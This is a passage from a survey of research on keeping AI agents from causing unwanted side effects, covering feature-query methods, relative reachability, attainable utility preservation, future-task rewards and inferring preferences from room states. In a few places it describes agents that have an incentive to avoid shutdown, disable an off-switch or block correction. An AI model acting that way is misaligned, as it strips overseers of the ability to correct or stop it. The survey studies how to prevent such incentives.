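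To prove that no safe policy exists, the robot must find at least one locked feature on every route. The two routes here form the groups {carpet, box} and {carpet, chair}. Finding that the carpet is locked would prove this, and so would finding that both the box and the chair are locked.

To establish that a safe policy exists, the robot needs a different list of groups, called *irreducible infeasible sets*. The features in each set block every route when all of them are locked, but leave a route open if any one of them is free. In the example, the sets are {carpet} and {box, chair}. If the robot knows of a free feature in every such set, a safe route must exist. The idea comes from work on linear programs that have no solution, where an analyst looks for the fewest constraints to remove. The robot, unlike the analyst, has to ask the user about a feature and can remove the constraint only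 if she says the feature is free.

The paper's formula for finding these sets is stricter than its definition, because it requires each set to share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose one route changes the carpet and box, another changes the box and chair, and a third changes the chair and carpet. Locking any two features blocks all three routes, so by the definition each pair is an irreducible infeasible set. But each pair shares both its features with one of the routes, so the formula finds no sets. A robot that took the empty list to mean that a safe policy exists would stop asking before its first question. It still wouldn't act unsafely, because it solves the linear program before it moves and would find no permitted policy.

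The simpler of the paper's two rules for choosing questions, the *set-cover heuristic*, scores each feature by its expected progress on both problems:

score = p × (share of uncovered infeasible sets containing the feature) + (1 − p) × (share of uncovered routes containing it)

Here p is the probability that the feature is free. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the box and the chair each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with the carpet.

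This rule gives both problems equal weight even when one outcome is much more likely. For example, if the carpet has a 0.9 probability of being free but the box and the chair have only 0.1 each, the chance that a safe route exists is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²), or about 17 per cent. The set-cover heuristic still starts with the carpet, which scores 0.55 against 0.5 for the box or the chair, and asks 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the box and then the chair usually proves within two questions that the task is impossible, and takes 2.09 questions on average.

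The *inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic* corrects this by estimating how many questions remain. For each problem, it divides the number of groups left to cover by the most groups a single question can be expected to cover, then multiplies the result by the probability of that outcome. It adds the two figures and picks the feature that leaves the smallest expected total. In this example, the estimate is 1.2 further questions after asking about the box and 3.3 after asking about the carpet. The true averages are 1.1 and 1.7, so the estimates are rough but rank the two features correctly.

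Zhang and colleagues prove that delaying a question never increases the average number of groups it covers. Because of this, choosing the most useful question at each step gives nearly the best result if the robot knows in advance which outcome is true. The robot doesn't know this, so neither heuristic has a general guarantee, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### From ten carpets to forty

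The tests again used carpets in a six-by-six grid, this time with five randomly placed walls and no guaranteed safe path. The first experiment used 10, 12 or 14 carpets, each with a probability of being free drawn at random between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 200 trials for each setting and compared the two heuristics with an exact method and several simpler rules.

More carpets led to more questions, but even with 14 carpets the average was only about three. Both heuristics came close to the exact method. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closer but took slightly more computing time. The exact method took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. It has to consider each relevant feature as unknown, free or locked, so each additional feature can triple the work. Six more features could raise the time to over eight hours per question.

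With the number of carpets fixed at 14, the researchers drew the probabilities from narrower ranges, such as 0 to 0.5 or 0.1 to 0.6. The two heuristics remained closest to the exact method. Searching only for a safe policy worked well when most carpets were likely to be free, and searching only for a proof of impossibility worked well when most were likely to be locked. Another simple rule had nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment, but did much worse in some of these ranges. So a designer who doesn't know how permissive the users are has good reason to work on both problems at once.

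The largest test had 40 carpets and 20 walls in a ten-by-ten grid. The exact method was too slow, so the researchers compared the heuristics with a baseline, a hypothetical questioner that already knew every answer and asked only the questions needed to establish the result. The robot spent at most five seconds listing routes and infeasible sets, then chose a question based on those it had found. Because the lists might be incomplete, it used the linear program to check whether it could stop. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to the baseline, and the average number of questions stayed below ten.

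Garriga Alonso had doubted that the human feedback would scale, and these results partly answer that doubt. A robot with 40 unknown features can finish after a handful of questions, and a rough search is good enough to choose the questions. But carpets make the planning unusually easy. Forty carpets have 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations of clean and dirty, yet a planner can ignore nearly all of them by treating each locked carpet as a cell that the robot may not enter. A planner can't ignore a box's position, because moving the box changes what the robot can reach afterwards.

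Pruning to relevant features reduces both the number of questions and the amount of planning, but the robot first needs the complete list of features and the model that the 2018 method also assumed. The program supplied both, along with the probabilities and the user's answers. Zhang and colleagues left several extensions to future work, including one person overseeing many robots. At three questions per task, ten robots that each do five tasks a day would ask that person 150 questions a day.

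Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, criticise both the 2018 and the 2020 methods for assuming that the agent already knows something about how its side effects arise. They also object to having the robot stop work when it can't avoid a side effect. In their example, a robot could keep a rug clean by taking ten times as long to push a box, and they suggest the user might prefer some dirt. Under the yes-or-no rule, the user could express that preference only by allowing the robot to dirty the rug freely, even to save a single second.

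### Asking about kinds of object

Grouping similar objects makes the labelling much faster. If the 100 objects in the house belong to 12 kinds, and the user's wishes depend only on the kind, she has 12 × 5 = 60 properties to judge. The 144 ordered pairs of kinds, including pairs of the same kind, give 288 relations. She can mark all 348 entries in 29 minutes instead of 28 hours. A robot that asks only about relevant kinds would need far fewer answers.

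Zhang and colleagues allow this shortcut only where the permissions are certain to be the same. Suppose the house has 20 boxes and the user would mind the robot moving only one of them, which holds glasses. If the robot asks about a box at random, it has a 19 in 20 chance of getting a yes, and it then treats every box as safe to move, including the one with the glasses. Extending a refusal to the whole group is much safer, since the worst result is a detour or an unfinished task, so a designer who is unsure about a group can still let the robot do that.

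Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a looser kind of grouping. Their robot sorts states into clusters with similar features and asks about a few states from each. It then asks more about the clusters in which the answers differed most from its predictions. With 20 states to ask about and cluster weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would sample 12, 6 and 2 states. A classifier extends the answers to states the robot never asked about. Anand and Saisubramanian report that this method used feedback efficiently in four simulated domains, assuming that every answer is immediate and accurate.

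Their robot initially assumes that none of its actions cause side effects, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. If it doesn't ask the user about an action, it can therefore cause damage instead of taking a detour. The clusters also depend on the listed features. If the list doesn't record what the boxes contain, the box of glasses looks the same as the others, and the classifier will probably treat it the same way.

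The count grows further when permissions depend on each other. For example, an interior door might be allowed to stay open only while the exterior door is closed. If every pair of features could have its own rule like this, the house with 10 objects would have 26,335 possible rules, and the house with 100 objects would have about 206 million. The robot would have to find the few that matter.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence that people need not state such rules one by one. In this method, a designer sets the weights of a few easily understood features while the program holds the rest fixed. The program asks about the features whose answers it expects to be most informative. In one experiment it asked only about simple rewards, which add up a separate score for each feature. From the answers it could infer a true reward with hundreds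 of interaction terms, which are scores for combinations of features. This is encouraging for a small problem, since even 25 features have 300 pairs. But the method infers only what the designer probably wants, so a robot that acts on the inferred reward is not guaranteed never to change a locked feature.

A user can also reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask by changing the house. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, point out that human feedback takes a lot of effort to collect and that how quickly an agent learns from it depends on how the agent describes states. They propose that the person make small changes to the environment instead. They tested whether people were willing to do this, and according to the 2022 paper, people generally were. If someone rolls up the carpet before the robot starts, she doesn't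 have to answer questions about it and the robot doesn't need a feature for whether it is clean, but she still has to foresee that the robot would dirty it.

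## Measuring lost options instead of changed features, 2018–2022

From 2018, researchers proposed impact measures that were meant to work even if nobody had foreseen the muddy carpet. These measures compare what the agent could still do, rather than the values of listed features. Breaking a vase loses more options than opening a door, because the robot can close the door again but can never put flowers in the broken vase. Breaking the vase should therefore incur a larger penalty, even if nobody listed the vase as a feature.

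An article from the Future of Life Institute explains why two older kinds of penalty are inadequate. A penalty for distance from a default outcome is the same whether or not the agent can undo the change. Requiring the agent to keep its starting state reachable does account for this, but if the task involves breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent can no longer return to that state, so further damage adds no penalty.

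### States that become harder to reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is the discount factor. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state s with the baseline state s′:

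d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 ), summed over all states y

Here |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and states that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

Suppose a room contains a closed door and an intact vase. In one step, the robot can open or close the door, break the vase, or wait, but it can never mend the vase. If we ignore the robot's position, the room has four states. The table uses γ = 0.9 and the starting state as the baseline.

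| State to reach | From the start | After opening the door | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Door open, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Door closed, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Door open, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

Breaking the vase incurs ten times the penalty for opening the door. If the robot closes the door again, the penalty returns to zero. With γ = 1, the penalty is zero for opening the door and 0.5 for breaking the vase.

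A simpler measure, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(s; s′), so it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives 0.1 for opening the door and 1 for breaking the vase. Since 1 is the maximum, breaking a hundred vases scores no worse than breaking one.

This weakness matters in the box grid of Leike and colleagues. Even on the safer route, the robot ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum unreachability penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one, which wedges the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalises the shorter route more, because wedging the box rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the unreachability penalty wedged the box and agents with relative reachability took the safer route, under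 all three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction).

Even so, relative reachability penalizes each broken vase less than the one before. Each vase doubles the number of states, and breaking one halves the number the robot can still reach. With γ = 1, the first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so once the robot has broken several, the penalty does little to discourage it from breaking more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback. This could correct the problem, but people would again have to specify what matters.

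### Auxiliary rewards

Alex Turner, who had proposed whitelisting under the name TurnTrout, switched his focus from reachable states to attainable rewards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a method called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards in addition to its task reward. The agent doesn't try to earn the auxiliary rewards, but it keeps track of how well it could.

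Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that reward. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |, summed over the auxiliary rewards

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from growing just because somebody multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by ten.

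In the same room, suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 point for each step that begins with the vase intact, and another gives 1 point for each step that begins with the door open. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| Attainable reward | If the robot waits | If it opens the door | If it breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Door open | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
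| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The robot incurs a penalty for opening the door even though this makes it better able to earn the open-door reward. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent can earn nothing once switched off, so avoiding shutdown increases almost all its attainable rewards. If only losses counted, the agent would incur no penalty for this. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their off-switch test with the inaction baseline, but warned that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making desirable changes.

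AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the door is open, closing it lowers the attainable open-door reward from 10 to 9.1, which adds a second penalty of 0.9. A robot that shuts the door behind it therefore incurs about twice the penalty of one that leaves it open. The baseline causes this, since relative reachability with the same baseline and discount would also penalise closing the door.

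Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, each with its own side effect:

- wedging a crate in a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

Each auxiliary reward assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The experiments also varied one part of AUP at a time to test which parts mattered.

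| Method | Grids in which it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP | none |
| AUP learned without a model of the world | off-switch |
| AUP penalising losses only | off-switch |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | vase on the belt |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | off-switch, vase on the belt |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |

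The agents used 30 random rewards by default, but five were enough. No one had specified that crates or people mattered. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve many others, so protecting a few arbitrary abilities also protects the ones people want.

Judging by the table, AUP passes all five tests mostly because of the stepwise baseline and the absolute value. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass them all if it used both. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, because relative reachability compares every pair of states. A room with twenty two-valued features has about a million states and a trillion pairs, but AUP needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary reward. This made it possible to try AUP in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world.

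In the grids, the penalty can also stop an agent from finishing its task. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent loses every attainable auxiliary reward at that moment, so the scaled penalty is 1. The goal is worth 1 point and the penalty is weighted by λ, so reaching the goal yields 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They replace the penalty with an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible:

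extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), summed over future tasks i

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β weights future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ] is the reachability of that goal from s.

In this form, the reward gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating it, since future tasks might involve the food. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that starts from the baseline state, and use

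Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the two agents need. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that requires it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

When actions have predictable results, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the room with the vase, the average value of future tasks is 0.9025 if the robot waits, 0.855 if it opens the door and 0.4275 if it breaks the vase. Compared with waiting, opening the door lowers the value by 0.0475 and breaking the vase lowers it by 0.475, the same amounts as the penalties in the first table.

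In four grids small enough for exact calculation, the agent with this reward caused no side effects and left other people's sushi alone. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting coins that then disappear. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest grid, which had three boxes and three coins. With a neural network approximating the reward, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. It still put about one box in three where it could not be recovered.

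Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the start of the task instead of from the previous step. This again gives the agent a reason to shut the front door against the wind, but also a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues describe the proposed remedy as rewarding every state in which the task is complete. They object that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

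The future-task paper takes the baseline policy as given. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna had raised the open question of how to define inaction outside toy environments. She also asked whether it was useful to measure side effects at all, or whether agents could learn to avoid them from human supervision.

### When two states count as the same

All of these formulas use a set of states, so someone still has to decide which differences make two states distinct, even though no formula has a term for a vase or a door. The table shows relative reachability for three descriptions of the same room, with γ = 1. In the last description, opening the door for the first time permanently scratches the latch.

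| The state records | Possible states | Penalty for opening the door | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door and vase | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Door only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Door, vase and scratch | 6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Breaking the vase loses no options if the description leaves the vase out. When the description includes the scratch that opening the door leaves on the latch, opening the door once scores two-thirds as much as breaking the vase, because the robot can never get back to an unscratched latch.

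The real world never returns to an exact past state. By the time the robot has shut the door, the hinges have worn a little, the air has moved and the sun is lower. A penalty for being unable to restore the starting state would therefore stay at its maximum whatever the robot did. The sushi grid has the same problem on a small scale, because its starting state is lost even if the agent does nothing. With the starting state as the baseline, the unreachability penalty stayed at 1 throughout. The agent left the sushi alone only because a constant penalty gave it no reason to do anything else.

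With an inaction baseline, relative reachability avoids part of the objection. This morning's sunlight is out of reach whether or not the robot acts, so it cancels out of the comparison. The scratch remains, because it would not exist if the robot had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chaotic environments, where almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline and a useful penalty weight λ is hard to find.

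Coarser features help, but Lindner and colleagues pointed out that chaos can also affect coarse features such as the weather. A more advanced system might also change its own features to make better predictions, and the designer would then lose control of how fine they were. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, but knew of no working method for this.

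The program in the 2018 tests also depended on exact matches. It began by treating each state as reachable only from itself, and recorded new routes as the agent moved between states. In a grid world, the state after the agent opens and closes a door exactly matches the stored starting state. Two camera images of a closed door almost never match exactly, so a robot that treated each image as a state would not learn that opening the door can be undone. It would need a rule for when a door is closed enough to count as closed. TurnTrout had asked about the same issue in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

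Auxiliary rewards also depend on a description of the world. A reward for an open door requires a definition of when a door counts as open. Random rewards can be generated without specifying the door, but each one assigns a number to every state in the description, so it can't distinguish two states that the description treats as one.

Random rewards are less useful for measuring lost options when a very detailed description divides the world into many states. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a robot can reach M states and stay in the one with the highest reward. On average, that reward is M/(M + 1). If breaking a vase reduces M from 4 to 2, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If M falls from a million to half a million, the average falls by only about a millionth, because the robot can almost always find another state with a reward close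 to 1. Discounting makes nearby states matter more, but the robot would still have many substitutes among them.

Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary rewards related to the job. A factory could train a robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use those skills to measure the impact of the robot's next task. The robot would be sensitive to anything that affected those skills, so nobody would need to list every possible accident, but the method protects only what the chosen skills depend on. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends AUP from Q-values to any scoring functions, which gives designers more freedom, but they still have to choose the functions.

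### Turner's case against world state

Later in 2019, Turner argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that researchers should have been asking why people consider some events a big deal, instead of how different two states of the world were. He answered that an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want. This requires some physical change, but most physical changes don't matter.

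For example, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but affect no one. Turner also asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus after forgetting what everything is made of. He expected the bonus to feel just as important, which suggests that the feeling doesn't depend on a detailed theory of the world.

He then gave himself three minutes to find counterexamples to his earlier proposal that impact is closely related to objects changing from one kind into another. His list included losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test at college, losing many of your memories and losing your sight. Lost keys are still keys and a locked door is still a door, so these are good counterexamples to whitelisting by object class. The locked room also shows that impact depends on the person, since a locked door is only a minor inconvenience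 to someone with a key.

In a note to the post, Turner conceded that a person's ontology matters somewhat. It can't treat the whole world as a single state, but it is adequate "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". People meet this requirement easily because they already know that they care about their keys. For a robot, the requirement is close to the original problem, since someone has to make sure that its description of the world can represent the keys and whether their owner can find them.

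### Whose values, and whose concepts?

A commenter on the post argued that an AI would seem to need a detailed understanding of people's values, and of the ontology they use, to judge how much an action affects them. Without that understanding, the AI would either do nothing or make many mistakes. If researchers could teach an AI human values that well, the commenter did not see what a theory of impact would add to safety.

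Another commenter replied that slightly wrong auxiliary rewards might still give a reasonable warning of large impacts, even though an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can might cause a catastrophe. The five grids give this some support, since the auxiliary rewards there were random. But those rewards were defined over states that already recorded the crate and the person. So people may not have to say exactly how much they value a vase, but the description of the world must still include it.

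Turner agreed with the second commenter and added that his theory explained why people find things impactful, but that he had not yet said what to build. He thought inferring the impact on people directly was probably too hard, and suggested asking why goal-directed AIs have an incentive to affect people catastrophically. He expected that the most promising approach would not require learning human values.

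Someone else questioned the example of the stars, arguing that a useful agent doesn't store the position of every atom because its representation gives weight to whatever affects its goals. The commenter said that if people matter so much that the agent might have to kill them to succeed, it will represent them in detail, which would provide a useful impact measure "for free". The commenter also argued that concepts such as "cat" and "vase" survive a change of ontology because the agent can translate them. Turner replied that this was a big part of his own point.

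The claim about useful representations is plausible for a powerful agent that people might obstruct, but much less so for a household robot. A robot crossing a room needs to represent a vase only as something that might slow it down, and has no reason to record whether the vase is cracked or was a wedding present. A representation suited to the agent's goals includes what helps or hinders the agent, which may be very different from what its owners would miss.

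One reply suggested treating two states as the same when the difference between them has little effect on what you can get. It matters little whether a pile of money fifty steps away is in front of you or behind you, because you can walk over and take it. It also matters little whether the money is on the moon or near Alpha Centauri, because you can't reach either place. The commenter suggested that people form concepts such as "within reach" to help them get what they want, and revise these concepts when circumstances change. For example, landowners could claim all the space above their land until air travel made that impractical.

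For the door, this again means defining its values by people's purposes, and the robot would have to know those purposes before it could decide which states were the same.

It was also unclear what an AI should protect when a person's concepts match nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI could protect either the happiness of ghosts, which do not exist, or the person's belief that they are happy, which could lead it to deceive the person. Turner added the case of a driver who will soon realise he is heading for a cliff. The realisation would lower his estimate of what he can achieve, so an AI that protected the estimate would distract him. Turner acknowledged that the theory was not yet precise enough to use as an explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid the problem by discouraging the AI from taking away people's power to get what they want.

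### Toxic waste and harmless waste

Lindner and colleagues argue that measuring lost options still requires someone to specify what is valuable. Someone must choose the possible goals used in AUP and the future-task reward, and a measure based only on the size of an impact can give the wrong outcome a better score.

Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the total mass of its waste. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, but one produces 10 kg of mostly toxic waste and the other produces 50 kg of oxygen. For any λ above zero, the AI scores better with the toxic reaction. Raising λ only makes the AI more likely to shut the plant down. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

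AUP can distinguish the two kinds of waste if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that depend on clean water or healthy fish. But Lindner and colleagues point out that these rewards would have to reflect people's values across all the states the plant could reach, and the designer could get them wrong just as easily as the original reward. The state must also record the waste's toxicity, or no auxiliary reward can depend on it.

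Lindner and colleagues also criticise how AUP estimates delayed effects. In the planning version, the agent imagines taking one action and then doing nothing for several steps, so an agent considering a jump can't include its landing in the estimate. They would let the agent imagine continuing with its current policy instead. A robot about to open a door would then count its plan to close it when estimating the harm of opening it.

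### An objective revealed later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) tried to state the problem that these measures solve. It describes a game between a person who knows the true reward and an AI that has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At some later time, the person reveals the true reward, and the AI pursues it from then on.

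Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy balances the average reward before the revelation against the ability to earn the true reward afterwards. If the person has a fixed probability p of revealing it at each step, the AI should act as if each state were worth

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[ R(s) ] + p × E[ V_R(s) ]

where R(s) is the immediate reward, V_R(s) is the most the AI could earn from that state onwards if R were the true reward, and both averages are over the possible rewards. The AI also discounts the future more heavily, by (1 − p)γ per step.

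With p = 0.1, a state with an average reward of 2 and an average future value of 5 scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, while one with an average reward of 1 and a future value of 20 scores 2.9. The AI should therefore accept a lower reward now to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues warn that this can go wrong if the AI keeps its options open by preventing people from correcting it, or wanders too far away for anyone to reach it.

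They used the game to grade AUP in the crate grid and the grid with the pacing person, revealing the true reward after ten steps. With the designers' intended reward, AUP scored 472 points higher than an agent without a penalty in the first grid and 495 higher in the second. With the opposite reward, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. If people turn out to want the crate wedged in the corner, an agent that has spared it can still put it there, but wedging it can't be undone.

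The results were less consistent for 1,000 random rewards. AUP scored higher in 78 per cent of cases in the crate grid, but in only 49 per cent in the grid with the person, where the median difference was close to zero. Turner and colleagues did not know why the results differed between the two grids. They also did not prove that AUP solves the game, and they described choosing a baseline as still more of an art than a science.

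The formula requires the designer to provide a probability distribution over everything that people might turn out to want. According to Turner and colleagues, the future-task method is approximately the case in which people are equally likely to want any state. They acknowledge that a realistic distribution is also hard to specify. If none of the distribution's possible rewards depends on the vase, the best policy in this game may break the vase to save a single step.

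## Learning which features matter, and tests in larger simulated worlds, 2019–2022

A household robot usually starts work in a home where people have lived for years, so the state of the rooms is evidence of what those people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used this evidence to estimate how much a person cares about each feature. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a room that somebody crosses every day, the robot can infer that she has probably been walking round it, even though it never saw her do so.

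### What an unbroken vase shows

Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), treats the person's reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

The designer supplies the features fᵢ, such as the number of broken vases, and the robot estimates the weights θᵢ. It assumes that Alice, who lives there, usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after it. For any set of weights, the robot can then calculate how likely the present state s₀ was:

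p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all pasts that end in s₀

It searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable, after allowing for a prior over the weights.

In an invented example, the direct route across the room breaks the vase, and the detour is worth 1 point less because it takes longer. If Alice doesn't mind broken vases, she takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If she gives a broken vase a weight of −3, the detour is worth 2 points more than the direct route, and she takes it with probability 0.88. The robot starts out considering these two weights, 0 and −3, equally likely, and treats each crossing as a separate choice.

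| Crossings so far | Chance of an intact vase if she doesn't mind | Chance of an intact vase if she minds | Robot's belief that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 97% |

The same room has a carpet, but the robot learns almost nothing about whether Alice likes walking on it, because the room would look the same either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a more informative case, in which a pristine carpet lies next to a paved path that leads to the same place. A robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off the carpet, but only if it has a feature for wear. Without that feature, it couldn't distinguish a pristine carpet from a worn one.

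### Five rooms, and a vase out of the way

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the stated task left out something that mattered. They added the inferred reward to the task reward, with a weight they tuned for each method. The table compares RLSP with three alternatives. The last room is the same as the first, but with the vase moved.

| Room | Task reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
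|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train that breaks if stepped on | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, stated in the task | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, not stated | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
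| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The penalty for changed features included the train's position, so the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. RLSP gave the position no weight because a preference about it did not help explain the state of the room.

The battery rooms show the main advantage over impact measures. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage the robot from replacing the battery, even though Alice wants it to. Because the train was running and one of the two batteries was gone, RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries, since the two preferences explained the room almost equally well. That mistake was harmless here, but it might lead a robot in a real house to throw away spare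 batteries.

RLSP failed in the last room because Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked through the vase. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point, the robot considered every possible one and avoided the vase. Having less information made the robot safer only because Alice's shortest route from some of those starting points would have led through the vase.

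In general, the method can protect only what people have had a chance to spoil. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. The robot can also be misled by a state that people don't want. In an example from the 2021 sequel, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot can't learn from the mess how tidy he would like the room to be.

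The designer still has to supply the features and a complete model of how the room works. Shah and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic, but say the robot needs them when it observes only one state. Without a model of the room, it couldn't easily tell whether people or natural processes had produced what it sees. One of the features was the number of broken vases, so the designer had already thought of the accident. In TurnTrout's terms, RLSP helps mark features as good or bad but doesn't list them. It could learn that a household keeps its fire door latched, but only if somebody had given it a feature that distinguishes a latched door from one resting against the latch.

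### Features learned from random movement

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, also has to do without a list of every possible past, which would be far too long in a complex world. It works in four steps:

1. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it, learns the features. Its training data usually come from an agent moving at random.
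2. Two other networks learn to run time backwards. One guesses what the person's last action was, and the other guesses the state before it.
3. The algorithm simulates several pasts backwards from the observed state, then simulates forwards from where they began, using its current guess about the reward.
4. It raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers the weights of those more common in the forward runs. Then it repeats the last two steps.

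Suppose the robot finds an intact vase but currently guesses that its user wants the vase broken. The backward runs contain an intact vase and the forward runs contain a broken one, so the algorithm lowers the reward for breaking it.

Lindner and colleagues considered letting the reward network learn its own features during these steps. They rejected the idea because one observed state contains too little information, so the network could learn to reward only that exact state.

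In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Deep RLSP had to infer a skill from states sampled while an expert program performed it. From a single state, it learned to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. From ten states of a cheetah running forwards, it scored 6,917 points, about half the expert's 13,236. On running backwards, Deep RLSP scored 7,917, but a much simpler method, which rewarded resemblance to the average of the observed states, scored 12,829. On balancing a pendulum, the simpler method scored only 6, compared with 303 for Deep RLSP and 1,000 for the expert. The learned features evidently contained enough information to recover some kinds of movement.

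These movement tests did not involve side effects. Lindner and colleagues also ran Deep RLSP in the 2019 grid worlds, where it behaved as intended in every room that the original method could handle. For those tests they went back to the hand-written features, because they did not expect an autoencoder to find the right ones. For example, two of the features in the vase room recorded whether the robot was at a particular door, but in the grid a door was just another location, with nothing to show that it was important. The researchers say their algorithm could also learn to avoid side effects, but they did not test this with learned features.

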